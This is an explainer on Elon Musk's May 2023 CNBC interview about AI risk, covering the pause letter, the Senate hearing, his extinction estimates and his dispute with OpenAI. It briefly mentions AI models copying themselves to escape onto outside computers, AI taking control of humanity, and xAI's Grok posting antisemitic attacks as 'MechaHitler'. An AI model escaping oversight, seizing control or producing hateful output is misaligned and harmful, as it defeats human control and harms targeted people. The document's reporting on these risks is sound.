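# Elon Musk's May 2023 CNBC interview with David Faber on the danger of AI

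## The broadcast of 16 May 2023 and its background

On 16 May 2023 David Faber, an anchor at the American business news channel CNBC, interviewed Elon Musk live on air at the Austin, Texas, factory of Tesla, the electric car company Musk ran. They mostly discussed Tesla and Twitter, the social network Musk had bought the previous October. Near the end Faber turned to artificial intelligence (AI) and asked Musk how likely it was to destroy humanity. Musk said he hoped the chance was small but that it was not zero. He had publicly backed a pause in AI development in March but now called it futile. He also claimed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would not exist without him.

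Musk was then chief executive of Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and Twitter. He had just chosen Linda Yaccarino to replace him at Twitter, where he would stay in the post for a few more weeks. He had also helped to found OpenAI, the best-known AI company, in 2015 and was about to compete with it. Faber was co-anchor of *Squawk on the Street*, CNBC's programme on the stock market. In its notice to other media about the interview, CNBC (2023) described itself as the world leader in business news, with 15 hours of live programming a day in North America and an audience of investors.

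Faber interviewed Musk shortly after Tesla's annual shareholder meeting. Musk had told shareholders there that he was staying on as CEO, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk dismisses speculation that he’ll step down as Tesla CEO* (2023). The day before, CNBC (2023) had billed the interview as a "Special Presentation" for 6 pm Eastern time (5 pm in Austin). They spoke in a meeting room overlooking the end of the production line, and Musk also broadcast the conversation on Twitter's live audio service. Musk recalled that Tesla's directors had a board meeting at about six, and Faber twice had to ask him for more time, once before raising AI and once while they were discussing it. The interview lasted about an hour, according to CNBC's write-up, *Elon Musk talks Tesla, Twitter, and why he tweets freely* (Rosoff and Kolodny, 2023).

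### The terms

OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. Such a model learns from enormous quantities of text how to continue the text a user gives it. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023. These systems could write essays and computer code, but Faber's question about the end of humanity was about machines that nobody had built yet.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI, because AGI could do the intellectual work of designing better AI and so speed up the development of its successors. Musk used the word "singularity" for the arrival of AGI, after which he thought events would be very hard to predict.

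An existential risk is a risk that something destroys humanity or permanently takes away its control of its own future. The second outcome would include a world in which everyone survives but machines make every important decision and nobody can take the power back.

### The pause letter

The pause Faber asked about came from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 and published by the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, campaigns against large-scale dangers from new technology. Max Tegmark, one of its founders and a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a friend of Musk's and asked him to sign the letter.

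Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model, so the pause would not have affected products already on sale, such as ChatGPT. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose it. During the six months, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would then audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

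The signatories' reasons, as listed in GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), ranged from disinformation and lost jobs to catastrophes familiar from science fiction. One danger they named was loss of control of civilisation.

Fortune (2023) immediately pointed out that nobody had explained how to verify the proposed pause. Two days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers suggested limiting the total computation used in a training run, because most researchers considered it a fair proxy for a model's power. They also conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. In response to the objection that rivals abroad would catch up, they said six months was too short for that.

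The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories, including Musk, saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. More than 1,100 people, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed when the press took up the story on 29 March, and the total later passed 30,000. Bengio, who founded the Quebec research institute Mila, also signed, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Somebody had shared the letter on social media before its release date, and the organisers had to remove false names that pranksters had added to the early list.

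No laboratory paused. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. After a year, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up. But he also pointed to government action: an executive order from President Biden on sharing safety test results, a British summit at which 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter, and Aguirre had an obvious interest in crediting the letter. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the organisers claimed to have started a worldwide conversation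 about AI risk. The hearing in Washington on the day of Musk's interview gives that claim some support, since a senator raised the letter there without prompting.

### The Senate hearing on the same day

A few hours before the broadcast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. VOA noted that it was his first appearance before Congress. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, sat beside him. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) opens with Altman's main message, that government intervention would be critical.

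*Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*, a rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), records Altman's proposal for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors to check the results. Smaller companies and open-source projects would face lighter rules.

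Human extinction came up only indirectly at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, read out an old sentence of Altman's that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus ended his own answer by observing that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said he feared his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not elaborate. Faber's question to Musk that evening was much more direct.

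Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses about the pause letter and mentioned Musk by name. Altman thought pausing for a set period was the wrong idea and preferred audits and safety standards. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he had done so "spiritually, not literally", to draw attention to the problem, and that he would rather put limits on releasing models to very large numbers of people. When Senator Cory Booker said "Nobody's pausing," Marcus agreed under oath that a pause was not realistic. Musk, who had also signed, later said much the same on television.

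On air, Faber brought up the hearing and asked how Altman's concern about disinformation might play out on Twitter. Altman, answering Hawley about elections, had worried that AI models could manipulate and persuade people in one-on-one conversations. Faber did not bring up the licensing plan or the argument over the pause.

### OpenAI up to May 2023

Much of what Musk said about AI concerned OpenAI's past, and it is difficult to follow without the dates.

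- December 2015: OpenAI begins as a non-profit research company with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) announces that its funders, Musk among them, have committed $1 billion, and that it expects to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Much AI research at the time takes place inside companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft, as Fortune (2015) remarks in its report.
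- February 2018: Musk leaves the board. The reason that OpenAI (2018) gives is a possible future conflict of interest, since Tesla is working more and more on AI. He is to go on donating and advising.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a commercial arm as a capped-profit company, a form that limits what investors can earn. The non-profit keeps control. Under the rules that TechCrunch reported, people with a financial stake may hold only a minority of board seats and may not vote where investors' interests and the mission could conflict.
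- July 2019: Microsoft makes its first investment, of $1 billion. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, sets the deal against the founders' original stand against corporate control.
- 2021: Microsoft invests again.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Microsoft invests for the third time. Microsoft (2023) describes the sum only as "multibillion". OpenAI (2023) states that it remains a capped-profit company under the non-profit's governance.

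At the time of the interview, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business, which depended heavily on Microsoft's money, and Musk had left that board five years earlier. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that in October 2025 the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a stated mission alongside profit.

By then Musk had a new AI company, xAI, which SpaceX later acquired. OpenAI dates the start of xAI to March 2023, the month of the pause letter, in a timeline it drew up for its legal fight with Musk. Faber asked how the venture, which he called X.AI, would differ from OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet. Musk declined to discuss it, saying that there was too little time and that he would explain it at a launch event. He then moved on to Tesla's work on self-driving cars.

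### The transcript and what Musk said about AI

The text of the interview comes from CNBC (2023), which labelled it an "unofficial transcript". It has many errors, such as "OAMs" for OEMs (original equipment manufacturers, here carmakers), "will only approve" for "will only improve", and "specist" for "speciesist", the insult Musk recalled from Google's co-founder Larry Page. Most of these are easy to correct, but an omission in the passage on OpenAI is harder. Musk describes a tug-of-war over recruiting the scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the transcript has only a dash where he names the person on the other side. The exact wording, and especially the punctuation, is therefore not very reliable.

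Musk told Faber that AI was a double-edged sword. He saw a strong probability that it would make life much better and bring an age of abundance, but also some chance that it would destroy humanity, which people should do whatever they could to reduce. He had signed the pause letter knowing that no pause would follow. He defended Twitter's paid verification as a barrier to fake accounts run by AI. He said that Tesla led everyone in AI for the physical world and that it would have its own "ChatGPT moment" that year or the next, when millions of cars would drive themselves. He also said that he had named OpenAI, given it something on the order of $50 million and recruited its key scientists, all because Page seemed careless about the dangers of AI. He compared its later turn to profit to a charity for saving the Amazon rainforest becoming a lumber company. He worried that Microsoft might have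 more control over OpenAI than its leaders realised, because it had rights to the software and to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. Faber last asked what Musk told his children about careers. Musk said he would advise them to follow their hearts and be useful to society, and admitted that he needed a deliberate suspension of disbelief to stay motivated in his own work.

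## What Musk said about the danger of AI, a pause and regulation

Musk described three dangers to Faber: AI might destroy humanity, flood social networks with fake people, or, even if all went well, leave human beings without a purpose. His answer on the first danger is only about a hundred words long.

### The argument about extinction

Faber asked what percentage Musk would give the chance that AI destroys humanity. Musk did not give one. In CNBC's transcript he makes a short argument instead:

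- AGI will make the future very hard to predict.
- There is a strong probability that it will make life much better and bring an age of abundance.
- There is also some chance that it destroys humanity. "Hopefully that chance is small, but it's not zero."
- People should therefore take whatever actions they can think of to minimise that chance.

Unpredictability alone does not establish how likely extinction is. If nobody can predict what will follow AGI, nobody can rule out extinction, but the chance could be one in five or one in a billion. This unpredictability also makes Musk's optimism harder to justify, because someone who cannot predict the outcome has no obvious grounds for calling abundance strongly probable.

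Even if machines produced an abundance, people without wages would need some way to get a share of it. Musk has since acknowledged this, suggesting in July 2026 that governments might have to redistribute wealth on a large scale to provide a "universal high income", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

Musk gave Faber no reason to think that AI would harm anyone. He came closer to giving one in the interview behind that article, The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), where he said he expected AI to surpass the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He compared people to chimpanzees and found it hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of something so much cleverer. This is a reason to expect people to lose control, but whether they would also die depends on the AI's goals. Business Insider reported that a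 week after the CNBC interview, Musk described a milder outcome, in which AI takes control to keep everyone safe and becomes an "uber-nanny".

Musk's claim that the chance is "not zero" is hard to dispute but establishes very little, because the dispute is about how large the chance is. Earlier in the interview he had made the same kind of point about election fraud, saying that there is bound to be some among 100 million votes, but that he thought there had been far too little in 2020 to change the result. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also puts the risk of extinction from AI at "not zero", and she told Fortune (2026) that anything more precise would be guessing.

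Musk presumably meant that people should make AGI as safe as they can while still building it. Taken literally, his conclusion would rule out AGI altogether, since the surest way to minimise its risk is not to build it, but he cannot have meant that because he was looking forward to the abundance and was about to start an AI company. If people do build AGI, somebody has to decide how much delay or expense a given reduction in risk is worth, and they need a rough estimate of the risk to do that.

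### What a small probability is worth

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%. About eight billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 1% of eight billion, or 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. A safety measure that lowered the chance to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. These figures leave out people who would have been born later. On this reasoning, someone who thinks AI will almost certainly turn out well can still consistently want governments and companies to spend a great deal on making it safer.

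Delay also has downsides. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent one in ten of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to six million more deaths, and the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points to make up for them. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how many deaths AGI would prevent and how much a pause would lower the risk, and nobody has measured either.

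A more general objection is that multiplying probability by stakes leads to absurd conclusions when the stakes are high enough. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an astronomical reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Someone could similarly invoke human extinction to demand nearly anything, however far-fetched the danger.

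The objection is strong if the chance is one in a trillion but much weaker if it is 1%, since people routinely insure their houses against less likely events. Musk's phrase "not zero" covers both cases, which is a problem for his argument.

### The numbers Musk has given since

Musk began to name percentages the following year.

- May 2023: At a Wall Street Journal conference a week after the CNBC interview, Musk again spoke of a "small likelihood" that was not zero, as Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk weighs in on a Google and Microsoft search rival*, reported.
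- September 2023: He told reporters after a closed meeting with senators that the chance was "above zero" but, he thought, low, according to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023).
- March 2024: He said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, that it was "about 10 percent or 20 percent". The quotation is in Kashmir Reader's *Elon Musk says there could be around 20 pc chances of AI*.
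- October 2024: At an investment conference in Riyadh he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- March 2025: Senator Ted Cruz asked him about killer robots annihilating humanity. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* has him answering 20%, maybe 10%, within five to ten years. In the transcript by The Singju Post (2025) he adds that the glass is "80 to 90% full".
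- September 2026: He gave China Media Group odds of about 90% for a good outcome and 10% for a bad one, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026).

Between September 2023 and March 2024, Musk's estimate of the danger from AI rose from a low chance to as much as one in five. IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* noted that he did not say how he had arrived at the figure. The figure then hardly changed in two and a half years, although AI improved enormously. His answers are not strictly estimates of the same thing, because the questions differed and an AI that "goes bad" need not kill everyone. Still, the range is alarming if he means it, since it includes one in six, the odds of losing at Russian roulette.

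Musk took the 10% to 20% figure from Hinton, who puts little weight on it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The highest estimate Axios collected is 99.99%, from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Because specialists disagree so much, Musk's figure is best read as a sign of how worried he is.

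In July 2026 *The Economist*'s editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk of the 10% to 20% figure and asked whether he still believed it. He avoided the number, replying that in the long run we are all dead and going on to the heat death of the universe. According to the summary attached to one transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he still held to 10% to 20%, but only Minton Beddoes used that figure in the interview. Musk repeated that the risk was "not zero" and said he had decided to look on the bright side.

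In the same conversation, Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. A permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe. Musk's percentages seem to cover only the outcomes he considers bad, and he does not appear to include the loss of control among them.

### Fake accounts

Musk was more specific about manipulation. He told Faber that the latest AI could pass basically every test meant to tell people from machines, so Twitter could no longer recognise a fake account by its behaviour. He wanted to make fake accounts expensive instead. To be verified, a user needed a phone number from a reputable carrier, a credit card and about $8 a month. To make it look as if the public held some opinion, he said, a manipulator would have to obtain a million phone numbers and a million card numbers, pay for every account, and keep anyone from tracing the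 accounts or noticing that they belonged together, which he thought was "impossible".

A million accounts at $8 each would cost $8 million a month, enough to deter most people but not a government. The phone and card numbers would be harder to get. A week later Musk told the Wall Street Journal's audience that the requirements made creating an account "10,000 times harder", which is a weaker claim than saying they made it impossible.

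His calculation also assumes that a manipulator needs a million accounts and has to verify them. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it had disrupted a Russian operation that used AI to run fake personas on X, formerly Twitter. The department identified 968 accounts. Verifying all of them would have cost less than $8,000 a month, and people can post on X without paying.

Payment also does not prove who runs an account. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because it judged the blue tick deceptive, since anyone could buy "verified" status without the company meaningfully checking who was behind the account. Musk was probably right that fees make the crudest mass fakery more expensive, but they did not achieve what he had told Faber was the fundamental goal, preventing AI manipulation.

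### Work without a purpose

The last danger came up when Faber asked what Musk told his children about careers. Musk imagined that AI had turned out well and become a "magic genie" that would do anything people asked. He wondered how anyone would find meaning in life if AI could do their job better than they could.

Musk said he had put "blood, sweat and tears" into his companies and given up time with friends and family for them. He was not sure the sacrifice made sense if AI would be able to do all of that work anyway. Thinking about it too hard demotivated him, so he relied on a "deliberate suspension of disbelief". The phrase usually describes an audience that lets itself be moved by a story it knows is invented. In Musk's case, it meant working as though his effort would matter in the long run, while suspecting that it might not.

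The worry applies best to work people do for its results. An engineer who wants a rocket to reach orbit may not care who designs it, so a better machine makes the engineer's effort pointless. But people also do things for their own sake. They still play chess decades after computers overtook the best players. Musk partly recognises this when he advises his children to do what they find interesting and fulfilling. He also wants them to be useful, which would be much harder if AI were better at everything.

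He also pictures a world in which AI has already overtaken people at every job. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that such a moment will come. In his Google DeepMind talk *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), he accepts that AI will become very powerful but treats its progress as a continuum. People would then have time to find other sources of meaning, though some would lose their occupations long before others. Musk returned to the subject with Cruz in 2025, saying he expected goods and services to become almost free and calling fulfilment the remaining challenge.

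### Signing a letter he expected to fail

Besides Tegmark's request, Musk gave Faber one reason for signing a letter he thought futile: he wanted his recommendation on record.

A person could sincerely want every company to pause and still expect none to, because one company would have achieved little by pausing alone while its competitors carried on. People vote for candidates who are sure to lose, and a signature can similarly show where someone stands or make a later proposal easier to pass.

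Musk's support for a pause is harder to reconcile with his starting an AI company. He incorporated X.AI in the same month as the letter, according to Nevada business records that the Financial Times found and Duffy and Maruf cited in *Elon Musk warns AI could cause 'civilization destruction'*. A ban on training systems stronger than GPT-4 would have done little harm to a company with no model, and would have given it six months to catch up. This does not show that he signed for commercial reasons, since he had been warning about AI for years. But he gave up little by signing, so his signature is weak evidence of how much he would sacrifice for safety.

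Musk recommended a temporary halt in 2023 but later played down his support for it. In 2026 he told The Economist that he had been just one of about 500 signatories of the pause letter, though there were far more. He added that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because abundance was the most likely outcome.

### Warning about AI while building it

The Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) noted in its headline that Musk made the announcement just weeks after calling for AI development to stop. Musk has given several reasons for building AI himself.

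Musk argued in April 2023 that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate people because "we are an interesting part of the universe" (quoted in Reuters' *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*). But curiosity would offer little protection. People find chimpanzees fascinating, and chimpanzees are still endangered. A curious AI might also keep only a few humans, or experiment on them. Musk has since added that AI should care about humanity and want people to be happy, which is closer to what safety requires, but he has not explained how a company could ensure that it does.

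He also wanted more competition, and at the Wall Street Journal event he called for "a significant third horse in the race" against OpenAI with Microsoft and Google DeepMind. By 2026 his main argument was that the race was inevitable. He told his biographer Walter Isaacson that October that no individual can halt it, so people can only watch or take part, and a participant might at least be able to steer. The conversation appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

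This only works if xAI is safer than its competitors, or makes them safer, and if adding another competitor does not speed everyone up. Musk's own account casts doubt on the second condition. He founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, and he told The Economist that he seemed to have accelerated AI without intending to. Fortune (2025) accused him of putting speed ahead of safety. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had just posted attacks on Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" there, and within days xAI released a more powerful version.

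The conflict came up again in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk replied that it "creates some safety risk". Savitt asked whether that risk applied to xAI, and Musk said yes, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He defended xAI by saying that for-profit companies can benefit society, and said his objection was to turning a non-profit into a business.

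Musk's lawyers also wanted to question an expert about extinction. *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the testimony and called it "ironic" that Musk, despite these risks, was creating a company in the same field. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that she added that people did not want to put humanity's future in his hands. She was ruling on what the jury should hear, not on whether AI is dangerous, and Musk could be right about the danger even if he is adding to it. But the conflict between his warnings and his company undermines any suggestion that people should trust xAI because its founder is worried.

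### Regulation

Musk does not call for AI regulation in the transcript of the CNBC interview, although some descriptions of the interview say he did. The closest he came was saying that people should take "whatever actions we can think of", and Faber did not ask which ones.

He had been much more explicit on Fox News a month earlier. He told the host Tucker Carlson that a regulatory agency should first seek insight into AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and only then propose rules. He compared AI with cars and rockets, which companies cannot sell or launch without meeting many rules, Fox News reported. He said AI regulation should not wait for a disaster because "the AI may be in control at that point", according to National Review. He also suggested that the government should be able to cut the power to data centres if software commands stopped working, Fox News reported. At the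 Wall Street Journal event he again proposed a government "insights committee" that would monitor the companies and suggest rules.

In November 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that regulation would be annoying but that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). His most concrete support came in August 2024, when he posted on X that California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would probably have applied to Musk's company xAI, so his support for it is better evidence of sincerity than his signature on the pause letter.

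xAI's own commitments have been more limited. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it promised, with other developers, to publish a framework for managing severe risks. It released a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version in August. In July 2025 it agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI but rejected the rest, objecting especially to the rules on copyright.

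By July 2026 Musk wanted AI companies to do most of the checking. He told The Economist that the leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, should talk every week or two and give each other a week or two to test new models before release. If rivals found a model very dangerous and its maker did nothing, they would alert the American or Chinese government, which could limit the release. He doubted that officials had the technical knowledge to judge a model, but thought competitors would have every reason to point out each other's faults. He compared this to the film industry's age ratings.

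Rival labs have the expertise to review each other's models and an incentive to find problems. But they may exaggerate problems to hold a competitor back, or go easy on each other because they all want to release quickly. The government would also act only after a company had built a dangerous model and refused to fix it, which is late given Musk's 2023 warning that AI might be in control by then. Companies already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, although its members do not show each other unreleased models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to it, but xAI did not when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported on Musk's proposal.

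## Musk's claims about OpenAI and what the record shows

Musk told Faber that OpenAI existed because of him, that its change from a non-profit to a for-profit business "doesn't seem legal", and that Microsoft might control it. He sued OpenAI the following year. Private emails, a founder's journal and sworn testimony disclosed in the case bear on all three claims.

### Whether OpenAI would exist without Musk

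Musk said, "I am the reason OpenAI exists," and a minute later, "It wouldn't exist without me." The second claim is more modest, because several people can each be indispensable to a new organisation without any one of them being the reason it exists. Musk pointed to the name, his recruiting, his money and his quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page.

Altman also wanted a rival to Google. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes this as a conclusion the founders reached together after months of discussion.

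Musk told Faber that OpenAI's name referred to open source, the practice of publishing software for anyone to use. The founders soon interpreted the name more loosely. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup", according to emails OpenAI published in March 2024. The founding certificate committed OpenAI only to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

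Musk described to Faber a tug-of-war that ended with Sutskever deciding to leave Google, and he called that decision the linchpin of OpenAI's success. But Greg Brockman, another founder, did much of the remaining recruiting. He drew up a list of leading researchers with help from Yoshua Bengio and hired nine of them as the first employees. At the trial, Bloomberg reported, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pointed out that Musk had also helped bring the OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla and had not objected to Neuralink, his brain-implant company, approaching others at OpenAI.

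Musk gave his quarrel with Page as his motive for helping to start OpenAI. He said he used to stay at Page's house and urge him late into the evening to be careful about AI. Google had bought the laboratory DeepMind and, by Musk's estimate, had three-quarters of the world's AI talent, yet Page seemed unconcerned to him. Musk said the final straw was Page calling him a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours his own species, for preferring human to machine consciousness. CNBC could not immediately reach Page for comment, according to its report carried by NECN.

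Max Tegmark witnessed a long argument between Musk and Page at a party and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page defended digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that it would not destroy everything people care about, and Page accused him of being "specieist". Tegmark is not a neutral witness, because he is Musk's friend and Musk had donated $10 million for his institute's research programme. But he published the story six years before the interview, so Musk did not make up the insult for television. It is harder to say whether Page was careless, because a person can welcome machine successors and still care whether they turn out well.

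Musk's figure for the money fell each time he gave it:

| Date | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | about $100 million | Musk, on Twitter |
| 16 May 2023 | about $50 million | Musk, to Faber |
| May 2023 | about $15 million | TechCrunch, counting only gifts it could trace to Musk |
| March 2024 | less than $45 million | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | $38 million | Musk, under oath |

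Bloomberg reported that when Savitt asked whether he had contributed anywhere near $1 billion, Musk talked about his reputation and ideas, and gave the last figure only after the judge told him to answer. According to Gonzalez Rogers, the $38 million included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. Musk gave first through YC.org, a charity that took donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. He then used donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants. These funds do not have to name the donor behind each grant, which probably explains why TechCrunch could trace so little.

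In its motion to end the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in charitable donations from 2016 to 2020. If that total includes the rent, Musk gave about 29% of it. He had told Faber that he was not sure of the exact number, and his estimate was about a third too high.

OpenAI plausibly would not have started in 2015 without Musk's money and fame, but he has a much weaker claim to be the reason for the company that released ChatGPT. He stopped his quarterly gifts in 2017, and in December 2018 he emailed OpenAI's leaders that without dramatic changes its chance of mattering next to Google was 0%. Altman told the jury that Musk had "abandoned us" and put OpenAI in a very difficult position, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft committed $13 billion, more than 300 times what Musk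 gave.

### The rainforest charity

Faber said Musk seemed very disappointed that OpenAI had become a for-profit business. Musk compared the change to a rainforest charity becoming a lumber company, "the exact opposite of what I gave the money for". He also asked why everyone didn't start as a non-profit and then move the intellectual property into a business, if doing so was legal.

American charities may own businesses and sell assets at a fair price, but they may not give assets away for private profit. They also may not spend money given for a specific purpose on something else. Doing so is a breach of charitable trust, which became Musk's main claim against OpenAI. Whether his rainforest comparison fits depends on what he gave his money for.

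Musk testified that he had attached two conditions to his donations, that OpenAI be open source and that it stay a non-profit. OpenAI argued that he had made general gifts to a charity, which created no trust. Its tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted donations, and it argued that Musk could not have imposed binding conditions because he had given legal control of the money to intermediaries. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about intermediaries. She also ruled that a condition could count even if it only matched what OpenAI already was, but she left open whether Musk had set one.

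If Musk gave money to keep OpenAI from becoming closed and profit-seeking, his comparison to a group that was supposed to save a forest but became a lumber company is quite good. It is much weaker if he gave simply to support OpenAI's mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. A lumber company destroys the forest, whereas selling a chatbot does not obviously stop AI from benefiting people, and it can pay for research.

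Musk was right about the intellectual property. Gonzalez Rogers found that after creating the capped-profit company in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the non-profit. The cap on returns was so high that investors and employees could receive more than $250 billion before the non-profit shared in what was left. Altman had told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit", and Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that he had told Musk how high the cap was.

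The non-profit kept legal control, though, which the charity in Musk's comparison apparently did not. At the trial, his lawyer, Steven Molo, used a comparison that allows for this, likening OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Museums can legally run shops, so in this version the complaint is about how much the for-profit arm took.

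Musk's support for a for-profit subsidiary in 2017 is the hardest evidence for him to explain. The founders had realised that donations would not pay for the computing they needed, and the structure they discussed was the same basic form OpenAI adopted two years later. Bloomberg reported that Musk would have held a majority interest and chosen four of the 12 directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk told the jury that new investors would quickly have diluted his stake. Early in 2018 he proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". When Faber asked whether he should have obtained some control in return for his money, Musk called himself "a huge idiot" but did not mention that he had tried to get it.

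After the talks broke down in September 2017, Musk told the others to leave or to continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and he refused to fund it until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. But that November, Brockman wrote privately in his journal that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because that would prove to be a lie if they changed the company's form three months later. He also wrote that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

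Brockman's journal is strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders were not fully frank with Musk, but weaker evidence that they misused his donations, since he had given about three-quarters of the money before he left the board in February 2018. Still, the objection also occurred to others. A few weeks after Musk left, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read about OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered in an email whether its big donors knew. He could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

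### From Faber's question to the verdict

Faber asked whether Musk had sued OpenAI. Musk replied with the rainforest and never answered the question.

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and withdrew the case on 11 June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court on 5 August. The new case grew to 26 claims against OpenAI, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed half of them before the two sides had exchanged all their evidence. In March 2025 she declined to block OpenAI's planned restructuring because it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

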